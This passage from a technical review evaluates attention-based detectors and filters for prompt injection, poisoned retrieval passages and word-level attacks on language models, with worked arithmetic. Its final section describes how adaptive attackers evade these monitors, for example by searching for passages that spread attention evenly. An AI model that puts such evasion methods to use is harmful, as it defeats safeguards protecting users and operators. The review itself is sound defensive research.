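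AlignSentinel measures how the tokens of the incoming text attend to the higher-ranking instruction, such as the user's task. Attention Tracker uses only the attention from the last token. For token *i* of the text *x* and token *j* of the instruction *s*, AlignSentinel collects the attention weights of all heads in a list *z<sub>ij</sub>*. The simpler version averages these lists before classifying the result:

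$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{ij}$$

The other version passes each list through a small neural network and then averages the outputs. This can preserve a local pattern that averaging the lists first would hide, such as a single sentence whose words place little attention on the user's task.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to create test cases for 80 agents in eight domains, such as shopping and coding. In each domain, they trained the detector on eight agents and tested it on two. For Qwen3-8B, both versions of the detector had miss rates and false positive rates of at most 1% in every domain. A second table gives higher but still low averages for the simpler version on tool outputs, at 4% and 2%.

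Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of the direct attacks, in which the user's message contradicts the developer's instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the developer forbids infinite loops in generated code, but the user asks for a function and says infinite loops are acceptable. Such a message changes a condition of the task without commanding a different one, so it may cause little distraction. Attention Tracker missed 1% to 49% of the attacks in tool outputs, depending on the domain.

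AlignSentinel's near-perfect scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the data. GPT-4o wrote the aligned and non-instruction tool outputs from one prompt and the malicious instructions in a separate step. Some malicious outputs contained only the injected instruction. A classifier could therefore recognise malicious outputs by their style and length, without comparing the instruction with the user's task.

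Tests on other benchmarks partly answer this objection. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the simpler version missed no attacks but flagged 3% of harmless inputs with Qwen, 9% with Mistral and 15% with Llama. The version with the small neural network cut these rates to between 0% and 6% and missed at most 5% of attacks. However, this benchmark contains almost no helpful instructions, so it can't test the distinction AlignSentinel was designed to make. IHEval is more relevant because it does contain instructions that agree with the task. Both versions made almost no errors on its tool outputs. When the conflict was between the user and the developer, the version with the small network still missed 4% to 10%.

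### Does a successful injection have to break the attention graph?

*Spectral Guardrails* makes a stronger claim than the other work, reporting a proof that a successful injection must collapse the algebraic connectivity of the attention graph. If this were true of every language model, it would support premise 2 and, to a large extent, premise 5, because no attacker could succeed without causing that collapse.

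An attention graph has one node for each token, and the links between nodes carry attention weights. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), a similarly named study of faulty tool calls, describes one way to build it. The program ignores the direction of attention and combines all the heads in a layer into one graph. If *W* is the table of link weights and *D* is a diagonal table with the total link weight of each node, the graph Laplacian is

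$$L = D - W$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The second smallest, *λ*<sub>2</sub>, is the algebraic connectivity, which is zero only if the graph falls into separate pieces.

Weak links between two groups of tokens do limit connectivity. If group *S* has |*S*| of the *n* tokens and the links between *S* and the rest have a total weight of *c*, then

$$\lambda_2 \le \frac{n\,c}{|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

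So if a successful injection almost cut the links between the instruction and everything else, connectivity would have to be low, but this doesn't show that a successful injection has to cut them.

An injected instruction can succeed without changing the connectivity of the attention graph. Suppose a simple network's heads give every token the same attention, regardless of the text. The attention graph then depends only on the number of tokens, but each head's output also depends on the values it takes from those tokens. If the user's instruction contributes 1 in favour of the label and the attacker's contributes 5 against it, the network follows the attacker's instruction. A proof that links an attack's success to connectivity therefore needs an additional assumption about how trained models follow instructions, and that assumption has to be tested by experiment.

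Losing the link between instruction and data need not disconnect the graph either, because both may remain linked to the start token. In a graph whose only nodes are the start token, the instruction and the data, suppose the links to the start token each have a weight of 0.5 and the link between instruction and data has a weight of 0.3. The connectivity is then 1.1. Removing the link between instruction and data lowers it to 0.5, so the graph stays connected, but more weakly.

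Existing evidence also casts doubt on the assumption. In the study by Eddoubi and colleagues, some jailbreaks succeeded even though most layers still attended mainly to the original request. Kawasaki and Lee found heads that attended more to the user's task under attack. Combining all the heads in a layer, as in the study of tool calls, would let increases in some heads cancel out decreases in others.

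The detector could work even if the proof does not cover real models. *Spectral Guardrails* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where attacks were hardest to detect from wording alone, the detector reached 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a method that only counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. That difference is too small to show that connectivity adds much information beyond vocabulary.

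### Length, position and other shortcuts

A classifier trained on attention weights can learn shortcuts, as Fomin showed for classifiers trained on activations. Gupta and Tembey cite another example, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), which studied one model that operates a computer from screenshots. They say that length, position or visual features could explain the near-perfect score of a probe for injected instructions. Such a score alone does not show that the probe detects malicious meaning.

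Length is a particular problem for attention weights because every added token takes a share of the attention. Attention Tracker creates each attacked sentence by appending an instruction to a harmless one, so the attacked version is always longer. Its selection rule could in principle favour heads that react to any added text. A useful control would append a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. If that sentence drew as much attention away in the selected heads as the instruction does, the detector would be measuring length. Hung and colleagues found only a slow decline with length in Llama 3, which makes this unlikely for that model but doesn't rule out an effect of position.

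Attention weights may still transfer better than activations, because they contain less information about particular words. Across the 12 combinations in which Kawasaki and Lee trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC was 0.79 for AttnDA, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a classifier that used the last layer's activations. Adding more detail to AttnDA made transfer worse. A version for Qwen that also learned how the heads vary together had an AUROC of 0.41 on InjecAgent after training on AgentDojo, which is below chance, compared with 0.84 for the simpler version.

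### Word changes and distractors

All these detectors are designed to find text that competes with the user's instruction. A word-level attack adds no such text, so the focus score has little to detect. In the example with the 50-token review, suppose an attacker misspells one word of the 20-token instruction and the tokenizer splits it into four tokens instead of one. If each of the four gets the same raw score as the original token, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.82, which makes the altered prompt look slightly safer than the clean one. Replacing a word with a one-token synonym might not change the score at all.

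Chan and colleagues found that altering words changed how widely GPT-2 spread its attention, so measuring this spread might reveal misspellings. However, a spelling checker can find most misspellings without white-box access. Detecting harmful synonyms this way would be more useful, but in the same study the pattern across heads was much weaker for synonyms than for random words.

Attribution scores are better suited than attention weights to detecting word changes. A defender could delete one word at a time and check whether any single deletion changes the answer. This takes one model run per word, and it would also flag legitimate words, since deleting "not" from a review can correctly reverse its label.

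Typing errors could also disturb a detector that looks for injected instructions. If misspellings change the attention of the selected heads, a threshold set on clean text may flag harmless misspelled text or miss a misspelled attack. A defender can test for this by adding typing errors to both harmless and attacked inputs and remeasuring the false positive and miss rates.

How well attention weights could reveal distractors depends on the model. In experiments by Kukreja and colleagues, distractors drew almost no attention away from the relevant words in Llama and Mistral, but drew some away in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. A detector might be able to use that loss, but useful text of the same length could also cause it.

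### How many alarms would be real?

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% would raise 95 real alarms and 999 false ones on those inputs, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Most of the tests are too small to establish such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless inputs, the number Gupta and Tembey used for each model, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. The Deepset test set has 116 texts in total, so a detector with a perfect score on it could still have a false positive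 rate above 2.5%.

The harmless inputs also have to resemble those the detector will receive in use. For an agent, that means long tool outputs with requests the agent is supposed to carry out, which are the inputs most likely to cause false alarms.

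## Using attention to remove or down-weight intruding text

A false alarm does the most harm when it makes the software discard a whole document, as happened to the agents in *AgentDyn*. Attention weights belong to single tokens, so a defender could in principle act on a few words and keep the rest. The defender can delete text with suspicious attention weights and run the model on what remains, or leave the text in place and change the weights while the model runs. A defender can also use attention to trace a bad output back to the text that caused it.

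Changing the attention weights directly tests premise 4, that moving attention back restores the right answer with acceptable trade-offs. Deleting a token is a less specific test because it removes all of the token's effects, not only the attention it receives. A successful deletion therefore doesn't show that the attention weights caused the harm.

### Deleting flagged tokens

Rennervate, which Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, deletes injected instructions token by token. It works as follows:

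1. The model reads the instruction and the data and begins to answer. For each data token, a program records the attention weight that each of the first 32 answer tokens gives it in every head. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 heads, so this yields 32,768 numbers per data token.
2. A small trained network condenses these numbers over the answer tokens. It gives each answer token *i* an importance *w<sub>i</sub>* and calculates a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation of the attention values *x<sub>i</sub>*:

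$$\mu = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i x_i^2 - \mu^2}$$

3. The network condenses the results over the heads in the same way, so that informative heads count for more.
4. Further layers turn the result into two scores for the data token, one for "injected" and one for "clean".
5. The program averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens, which smooths out isolated errors, and labels each token.
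6. It deletes the tokens labelled "injected" and gives the remaining text to the model. If more than five flagged tokens stand in a row, it also reports an attack.

The researchers trained the network on about 100,000 prompts, most of which contained an injected question with a known short answer, such as the name of the first month. If that answer appears in the output, the model has followed the injection. The table shows the results on new prompts of the same kind, plus one result for grammar correction, a task not in the training data. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the output from the cleaned text to the output from the original, unattacked text, so 50% means no loss.

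| Model | Detection accuracy | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Rennervate | Win rate, familiar tasks | Win rate, grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 99.1% | 85.9% | 0.1% | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| Dolly | 97.9% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% | 16.6% |
| Falcon | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 | 99.4% | 67.1% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 12.3% |

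On familiar material, deletion stops nearly every attack and has little downside. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to find and remove the injections, attacks still succeeded 8% to 10% of the time. StruQ did about as well as Rennervate on Llama 2, with an attack success rate of 0.3%, but it requires fine-tuning the model.

False positive rates ranged from 0.5% to 2.4%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the Llama 2 version would raise about 99 true alarms and 460 false ones per 100,000 inputs. False alarms are more tolerable here than in a filter that rejects documents, because each may remove only a few words. But the published algorithm also deletes flagged tokens from texts it classifies as clean. The win rates come only from attacked texts, so they don't measure the damage to harmless ones.

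Results on new tasks were less consistent. Zhong and colleagues paired five datasets so that one supplied the user's task and another the attacker's. Detection accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, and false positive rates reached 21.5%. In the worst case, attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded 23.9% of the time, down from 88.2%. Zhong and colleagues describe the win rates on these tasks as generally close to 50%, but only eight of the 25 fall between 40% and 60%.

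Win rates for grammar correction were low partly because wrongly deleting one word changes the sentence the model has to correct. The injections also included material for the attacker's task, such as a pair of sentences to compare, and some of it remained after the command was removed. When the injected commands came without such material, win rates for grammar correction rose to between 17% and 35%. But leftover material can't explain every loss. When Llama 2 had to judge whether two sentences meant the same, its win rate was 9.8% with the extra material and 10.6% without it.

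In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3, Attention Tracker reached 83.2% accuracy and Rennervate reached 99.4%. Rennervate had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data, but it also uses more of the answer. When the Dolly version was given only the first answer token, its accuracy fell to 80.9%, and four tokens raised it to 96.7%. Apparently much of the useful signal appears after the model has started to respond. An application therefore has to hold back the answer, and any agent action, until the check is complete.

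The design of the condensing steps affected results on new tasks. A version that pooled only over answer tokens scored 99.5% on the familiar test, compared with 97.9%, but lost more than 11 points on two of the five new combinations. Kawasaki and Lee had seen the same pattern when they added detail to AttnDA.

Two of Rennervate's errors are consistent with how earlier detectors behaved. It missed an injected question, flagging only two words of it. The attack did no harm, since the model had treated the question as ordinary text and not answered it. Rennervate also raised a false alarm on a harmless role-playing prompt that contained instructions for a task, and helpful instructions are a familiar cause of false alarms.

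### A token filter that reads another model's attention

*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) also deletes single tokens, but it takes its attention weights from Longformer, a separate language model that reads text but does not generate it. GuardNet represents the prompt as a graph with one node per token, and links tokens that are adjacent, related by grammar, or attend strongly to each other. A graph neural network, which lets each node's features depend on those of the nodes linked to it, first decides whether the whole prompt is an attack. If it is, a second graph neural network marks the tokens to delete.

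The researchers tested GuardNet on jailbreaks and prompt leaking, where the user is the attacker. Its F1 score for single tokens was between 74% and 91%, compared with between 48% and 75% for earlier methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tokens that belong to the attack, and recall, the share of the attack's tokens that the filter flags. If both are 80%, a fifth of the attack's tokens stay in the prompt and a fifth of the deleted tokens are harmless.

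GuardNet works without access to the model it protects, so it can be used with commercial models. For the same reason, its results don't show whether the protected model's own attention shifts under attack. Such a filter is more like a text classifier that uses grammar and context than like Attention Tracker.

### Dropping whole passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who can add a passage to the collection can plant a false answer there. Such a passage contains no injected instruction, and it is too relevant to the question to count as a distractor. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for both false passages and passages with injected instructions.

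They start from the premise that one poisoned passage among ten must influence the answer far more than each of the others to determine it. They found that a few of its tokens, typically the words of the false answer, draw most of the attention. On one set of questions, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received an average of 2.1% of Llama 2's attention to all the passages, compared with 0.67% for the most-attended token in a harmless passage.

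The filter averages the attention weights over all heads and layers and adds them up over the answer tokens. If *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the resulting attention from answer token *i* to passage token *j*, a passage *z* gets the score

$$S(z) = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z)} A_{ij}$$

where Top<sub>α</sub>(*z*) contains the *α* most-attended tokens of the passage. The researchers tried 5, 10 and all tokens. Using a fixed number stops long passages from scoring high merely because they are long. The filter then does the following:

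1. It sorts the passages by score, because text near the end of a prompt tends to get extra attention wherever it comes from.
2. It converts the scores into percentages of their total and calculates the variance.
3. If the variance exceeds a threshold, it removes the passage with the highest score and measures again.
4. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the defender expects an attacker to have planted.

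The researchers set the threshold at 26.2, one standard deviation above the mean variance for clean passages in one dataset. In the main tests, one of the ten passages was bad. The table gives averages over five models, calculated from the individual results for the version that counts all tokens. The columns that show results under attack also average over two types of attack, a false passage and an injected instruction.

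| Questions | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, filter | Attacked accuracy, no filter | Attacked accuracy, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News quiz, multiple choice | 61.4% | 57.7% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 24.3% | 7.5% |
| News quiz, open answers | 66.0% | 61.4% | 41.3% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| Natural Questions | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% | 51.0% | 22.5% | 7.0% |

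The averages in the paper's text are slightly better because they use the best of the three token settings for each model, which a defender couldn't know in advance. The filter still restores much of the performance lost to the attacks, but it lowers scores on clean passages by about four points. For GPT-4o, one of the five models, the researchers used attention weights from the open model Mistral-7B.

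Against injected instructions, the researchers got better results without attention, by having a separate program rank the passages by relevance and removing the top one. With the ranking model ColBERTv2, attacks succeeded less often than with the attention filter in eight of nine comparisons. The injected passage repeated the user's question word for word, so it ranked first, but an attacker could easily leave the question out. The attention filter has a clearer advantage against false passages written to sound natural, and, unlike the ranking method, it doesn't have to remove a passage from every clean set.

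### The same deletion, with opposite results

Suppose a user asks when the Rex cinema closed, and the application retrieves ten passages. Six of them give 1987 and three describe the building. The tenth lists closing dates from another town, including a different Rex that closed in 1994. The model answers "1994". The passage about the other town gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each, so the variance is

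$$\frac{(28-10)^2 + 9\,(8-10)^2}{10} = 36$$

This exceeds 26.2, so the filter removes the distractor. The model then reads nine passages, six of which agree, and answers "1987".

Now suppose that only one passage gives the date and the other nine describe the seats and the architecture. The model correctly answers "1987", again giving 28% of its attention to that passage and 8% to each of the others. The variance is again 36, so the filter removes the only evidence for the answer. When the other nine passages share the remaining attention equally, the filter removes any passage that gets more than about 25%, whether or not it is misleading.

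According to Choudhary and colleagues, the two cases differ in whether the harmless passages agree on the answer and at least two of them contain it. In their tests on clean passages with Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed something 24% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about five points. Roughly one in five of these unnecessary removals therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

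Accuracy fell more when the passages came from Wikipedia. When the filter counted five tokens per passage, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43% for Mistral and from 46% to 34% for Llama 2. On HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on two passages together, it fell from 51% to 40% for Mistral and from 36% to 27% for Llama 2. The version that counts all tokens scored the same as no filter in all four cases, which suggests that it rarely removed anything that mattered.

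A defender could compare the answers before and after the deletion, but if they differed, the defender still wouldn't know which is right. In the cinema example, the filter changes the answer in both cases.

### Changing the weights while the model runs

Reweighting avoids the all-or-nothing choice, because a passage that loses half its attention can still contribute. Attention steering, or PASTA, which Qingru Zhang, Chandan Singh and colleagues proposed in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, is the simplest form. A user marks the tokens that matter, and in selected heads a program scales down the attention to all others. If *G* is the set of marked tokens, the new weights are

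$$a'_j = \begin{cases} a_j / C & \text{if } j \in G \\ \alpha\, a_j / C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C = \sum_{j \in G} a_j + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} a_j$$

where *α* is a small number such as 0.01 and *C* makes the weights add up to one.

If a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the instruction, 0.20 to a review and 0.70 to the start token, setting *α* = 0.01 raises the instruction's share to 0.92 and lowers the review's to 0.02. An injected instruction inside the review would lose almost all its attention in this head, but so would the words the model needs to rate the review. Marking the review as well would protect both those words and the injected instruction, unless a detector had already located the injection.

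PASTA limits this damage by changing only some heads, which its developers choose by testing them on several tasks. They designed it to help models follow difficult instructions and use new facts in a prompt, and did not test it as a defence against attacks. It could plausibly still restore attention to a user's instruction, but the heads have to be chosen well, as the arithmetic shows. Kukreja and colleagues also found that heads with equal attention to a distractor can do very different amounts of harm.

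Lujia Shen and colleagues designed Dynamic Attention (2024) specifically for word-level attacks on transformers. Its first part, attention rectification, masks or weakens the attention to chosen tokens so that no single altered word can dominate the result. Its second part, dynamic modelling, varies which tokens are chosen, which makes it harder for an attacker to search for a harmful word. The method needs no retraining and no knowledge of the task.

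This resembles the random masking used in voting, except that the word stays in the text and the model runs only once. It has a similar weakness. If an attacker misspells "negative" in the labelling instruction and the program weakens the attention to that word, the attack loses influence, but so does one of the model's two permitted answers. A spelling corrector would restore the word instead. Down-weighting makes more sense for substitutions in the data, where other words usually carry the same meaning. In the example review, a model can do without "good" if it still reads that the writer left happy.

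The GPT-2 experiment by Chan and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that attention is the right place to intervene against altered words. It leaves unanswered why Dynamic Attention would work, though it doesn't refute the method.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) addresses distractors in long prompts. It identifies "contextual heads", attention heads that strongly affect how a model divides its attention among passages, and attributes distraction to these heads giving too little attention to the relevant passage. Increasing attention to that passage helps but requires knowing which passage is relevant, so the paper also looks for a general adjustment that doesn't require this knowledge.

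The adjustment works on the raw scores, which a head computes from a query *q* for the current token and a key *k<sub>j</sub>* for token *j*. If *d* is the length of these lists, adding a fixed list of numbers *v* to the query changes the score to

$$\frac{(q + v)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_j + \frac{v \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Tokens whose keys point in the same direction as *v* gain attention. Raising a token's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to an unchanged token by about 2.7. The method uses such directions for both queries and keys. If relevant passages share a recognisable feature in their keys, the model can attend to them more without anyone marking them.

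This approach best fits distractors, but it relies on the model already separating relevant from irrelevant text internally. A distractor that closely resembles the question may share the same feature as relevant text and gain attention too. Distractors of this kind did the most damage in *Lost in the Noise*.

*CachePrune* (2025) defends against injected instructions using attribution instead of attention. A transformer's key-value cache stores the keys of earlier tokens and the values that its heads weight and add up, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. CachePrune uses attribution scores to find the cached features that make the model treat data as a command, and removes them, leaving the text and the rest of the cache in place.

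An injected word can therefore keep its attention weight and still lose its influence. If CachePrune succeeded, that would support premise 4 only loosely, because its repair doesn't move attention back.

### Tracing an output to its source

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find which part of the context produced a bad output, once someone has noticed one, such as a wrong answer or a suspiciously glowing review of a scientific paper. The method gives the instruction, the context and the output to an open model and ranks the passages in the context by how much the output tokens attend to them.

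Averaging the attention over all the tokens in a passage works moderately well. One problem reducing its accuracy is that most tokens in an influential passage get little attention, so the average hides the few that matter. The researchers therefore average only the attention on the five most-attended tokens of each passage.

The other problem is competition. If an attacker plants several passages with the same false answer, they share the attention, and each looks less important. In the extreme case of *m* tokens with identical keys, the softmax gives them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/*m*. The researchers reduce the competition by drawing 30 random subsets that each contain 40% of the passages. With five bad passages among 50, an average subset contains 20 passages, of which two are bad. If *e<sub>b</sub>(t)* is the score of passage *t* in subset *b*, its final score is

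$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b\,:\,t \in b} e_b(t)$$

This formula introduces some avoidable noise. A passage appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, but one that happens to appear in only nine scores about 25% lower for that reason alone. Dividing each passage's score by its number of appearances would remove this effect.

The next table compares AttnTrace with plain averaging and with a method that doesn't use attention. That method gives the model one passage at a time and measures how probable the bad output becomes. Precision is the share of the five top-ranked passages that were malicious. Recall is the share of all malicious passages that were ranked in the top five.

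| Test set | Malicious text | Plain averaging, precision | One at a time, precision | One at a time, seconds | AttnTrace, precision / recall | AttnTrace, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Instructions | 0.77 | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 0.72 | 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 44.0 |
| QMSum | Instructions | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 19.4 |
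| Natural Questions | False passages | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 8.5 |
| HotpotQA | False passages | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |
| MS-MARCO | False passages | 0.84 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 5.8 |

Recall is lower for injected instructions mostly because of how the test was set up. Some instructions were split across two passages, so MuSiQue had about six malicious passages, and a list of five can't contain them all. For instructions, testing one passage at a time is nearly as accurate and several times faster, so AttnTrace is worth its extra time mainly for false passages. It should also do better when two passages affect the answer only in combination, because testing them separately misses their joint effect.

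A defender can also use tracing as a filter by deleting the traced passages and running the model again. When Wang and colleagues did this with six kinds of injected instruction, the attack success rate fell from 57–86% to 1–3%. With three injected copies, precision was about 0.7, so one or two of the five deleted passages were harmless. The results show that the model mostly stopped giving the attacker's answer, but not whether it gave the right answer instead.

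AttnTrace always returns some top passages, even when the output is correct. In that case they are probably the evidence for the output, as in the second cinema example, so deleting them after every request would be a mistake. The method needs an independent sign that the output is bad, or a detector that checks the passages it finds.

Wang and colleagues combined AttnTrace with the detector Attention Tracker and tested them on contexts of about 11,000 words. They used AttnTrace to select the three most influential passages and gave only those to Attention Tracker. For the simplest attack, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95, the false positive rate fell from 13% to 6%, and the share of missed attacks fell from 64% to 21%. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, Attention Tracker's main weakness was long tool outputs, so shortening the input first may help there too.

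In another demonstration, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to review a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Using Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o-mini, AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first. In larger tests with the same substitute model, deleting the traced passages lowered the success rate of injected instructions against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

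### Cost, access and the attacks tested

In the table, "substitute" means that a defender without white-box access can take the attention weights from an open model.

| Method | Tests | Access | Extra computation | Loss or risk on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennervate | Injected instructions | White-box; substitute proposed | First 32 answer tokens, then a new answer | Small on familiar tasks, severe on grammar correction |
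| GuardNet | Jailbreaks, prompt leaking | None to the protected model | A separate encoder and two small networks | Deletes some harmless tokens |
| Passage filter | False passages, injected instructions | White-box or substitute | New attention measurement after each removal | About 4 points; 9 to 16 in one setting with open models |
| Dynamic Attention | Word changes | White-box | Little | Weakens words the task may need |
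| PASTA | Difficult instructions, no attacks | White-box | Selecting heads in advance | Unmarked data loses attention |
| Focus Directions | Irrelevant context | White-box | Finding heads and directions in advance | May favour similar distractors |
| *CachePrune* | Injected instructions | White-box | Attribution in advance | May remove features the task needs |
| AttnTrace | Injected instructions, false passages | White-box or substitute | 6 to 44 seconds per case | None unless the defender deletes the traced text |

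The evidence for premise 4 is therefore strongest for deletion, and for text that commands the model or states a false answer. One method is dedicated to word changes and another to distractors, and both change the weights. System 2 Attention also removes distractors, but by rewriting the text, so customers of commercial models can use it even though they can't use Focus Directions.

Such customers can use some of the other methods by running a substitute model, but this works only if both models attend to the same text. AttnTrace has an advantage here because the defender gives the substitute the bad output along with the context, so the attack doesn't have to work on the substitute too. A filter that relies on the substitute's own answer could miss an attack that works only on the commercial model.

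## When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows that a program checks attention weights can look for text that controls the model's answer without setting off the check. Premise 5 is that no such text exists. Most tests have used fixed attacks, and the failure of those attacks is no evidence for the premise. The designers of three attention-based defences also tested them against attackers who adapted to them.

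### Why a low success rate on a fixed list means little

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures the average success rate over that list. An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. Lowering the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces this to 18%. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success at 1% per attempt, and 693 at 0.1%. That difference matters if a person has to write every attempt, but much less if a program generates them.

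Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose one application in a hundred is vulnerable to every attack and the rest to none. The average success rate is 1%, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen application is also 1%. If instead one attack on a list of 100 works against every application and the other 99 work against none, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who tries the whole list will find the one that works and can then use it everywhere. The formula also leaves out learning, which makes an adaptive attacker's later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

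Alarms help the defender. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, each failed attempt has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, and the defender locks the attacker out after the first alarm. The attacker's chance of succeeding is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.198), or about 5%, even with unlimited attempts. But the defender has to recognise that the attempts come from the same person. This is feasible for a user with an account and much harder for injected instructions, which may each be on a different web page.

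*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompting defences, one that marks the data and one that repeats the user's task. Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, although both defences had looked safe, with an attack success rate of 1%. *May I Have your Attention?* (Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested the fine-tuned defences StruQ and SecAlign with white-box access and found that they did not provide the security claimed for them. None of these four defences uses attention weights, but the results are a reason to be wary of any defence tested only against fixed attacks.

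### How three attention-based defences held up

The table shows attack success rates with each defence in place. The adaptive attackers adjusted their text by automatic search.

| Defence | What the adaptive attacker could use | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filter | All the passages and the model's internal values | 4–13% | 10–35% |
| AttnTrace, with the traced text deleted | The model's internal values | 2% | 2% |
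| Rennervate | The model's answers | 0–0.2% | 0–19% |
| Rennervate | Internal values of the model and the detector | 0–7% | 0–5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they differ in their attacks, models and questions, and in how hard the attacker tried to evade the defence.

An attacker with white-box access clearly got past only one defence, the passage filter, which removes passages that draw an unusually large share of the attention. Choudhary and colleagues gave their simulated attacker the question, the genuine passages and full access to the model. A search program revised a false passage for up to 100 steps to keep the attacker's answer while spreading attention more evenly over the passages. The average success rate across two models, three sets of questions and two search methods was 22%. Each combination used only 20 questions, so the highest rate, 35%, is seven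 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 59%.

It is hard to tell how much the attacker gained by adapting, because the researchers gave priority to questions on which earlier attacks had worked against an unprotected system. The adaptive attacks therefore faced easier targets than the fixed ones. This also makes the researchers' claim that adaptive attacks still do worse than attacks on an unprotected system unreliable. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the adaptive attacks succeeded 25% and 35% of the time despite the filter, while the fixed version succeeded 9% of the time without a filter. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same questions.

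The success rate also understates the damage. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the system gave the right answer 35% of the time, the attacker's answer 22% of the time, and neither 43% of the time. The model would have failed on some of these questions without an attack, but an attacker who only wants to prevent a right answer probably succeeded more than 22% of the time.

Evading this filter did make the attack harder. Removing the words of the false answer lowered the variance but made the model less likely to give that answer, so the program had to find replacements that kept the variance low and the false answer likely. This took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question on average, around a thousand times as long as producing the original false passage. The result was also specific to one question, one model and one set of passages. Five hours of computing is little effort for falsifying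 one valuable answer, so for many attackers the greater obstacle is probably knowing exactly which passages the system will retrieve.

AttnTrace traces a bad output to the passages that drew the most attention. In Wang and colleagues' test, the attacker failed to hide the malicious text from it. They had made the attacker's task easier by using attention from only one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so the attacker had only that layer to control. The attacker's program adjusted a string at the beginning or end of the malicious text. The table shows how often the attack worked before AttnTrace removed anything.

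| Aim of the search | String at the beginning | String at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 90% | 80% |
| The attacker's answer | 100% | 98% |
| Low attention | 28% | 62% |
| Both | 94% | 98% |

In every successful attack, AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first. Deleting that text brought the success rate down to 2%, the same as without an attack.

The third row is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it looks. The attack became less effective when the search selected only for low attention, but that search ignored whether the model still gave the attacker's answer, so the text could have lost its force for reasons unrelated to attention. Changing the same number of tokens at random would be a useful control. When the search selected for both low attention and the attacker's answer, the attack stayed strong but attention on it stayed high. In the example that Wang and colleagues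 show, the search had difficulty getting average attention on the malicious text below about three times the usual level for clean text.

The search also targeted a different quantity from the one AttnTrace uses. It reduced the average attention over all the tokens in the malicious text, while AttnTrace scores the five most-attended tokens in random subsets of the passages. Suppose a text has five tokens with an attention weight of 0.02 and 45 with a weight of 0.001. Halving the 45 small weights lowers the average by about 16% but leaves the top-five score unchanged. An attacker who minimised AttnTrace's own score might do better.

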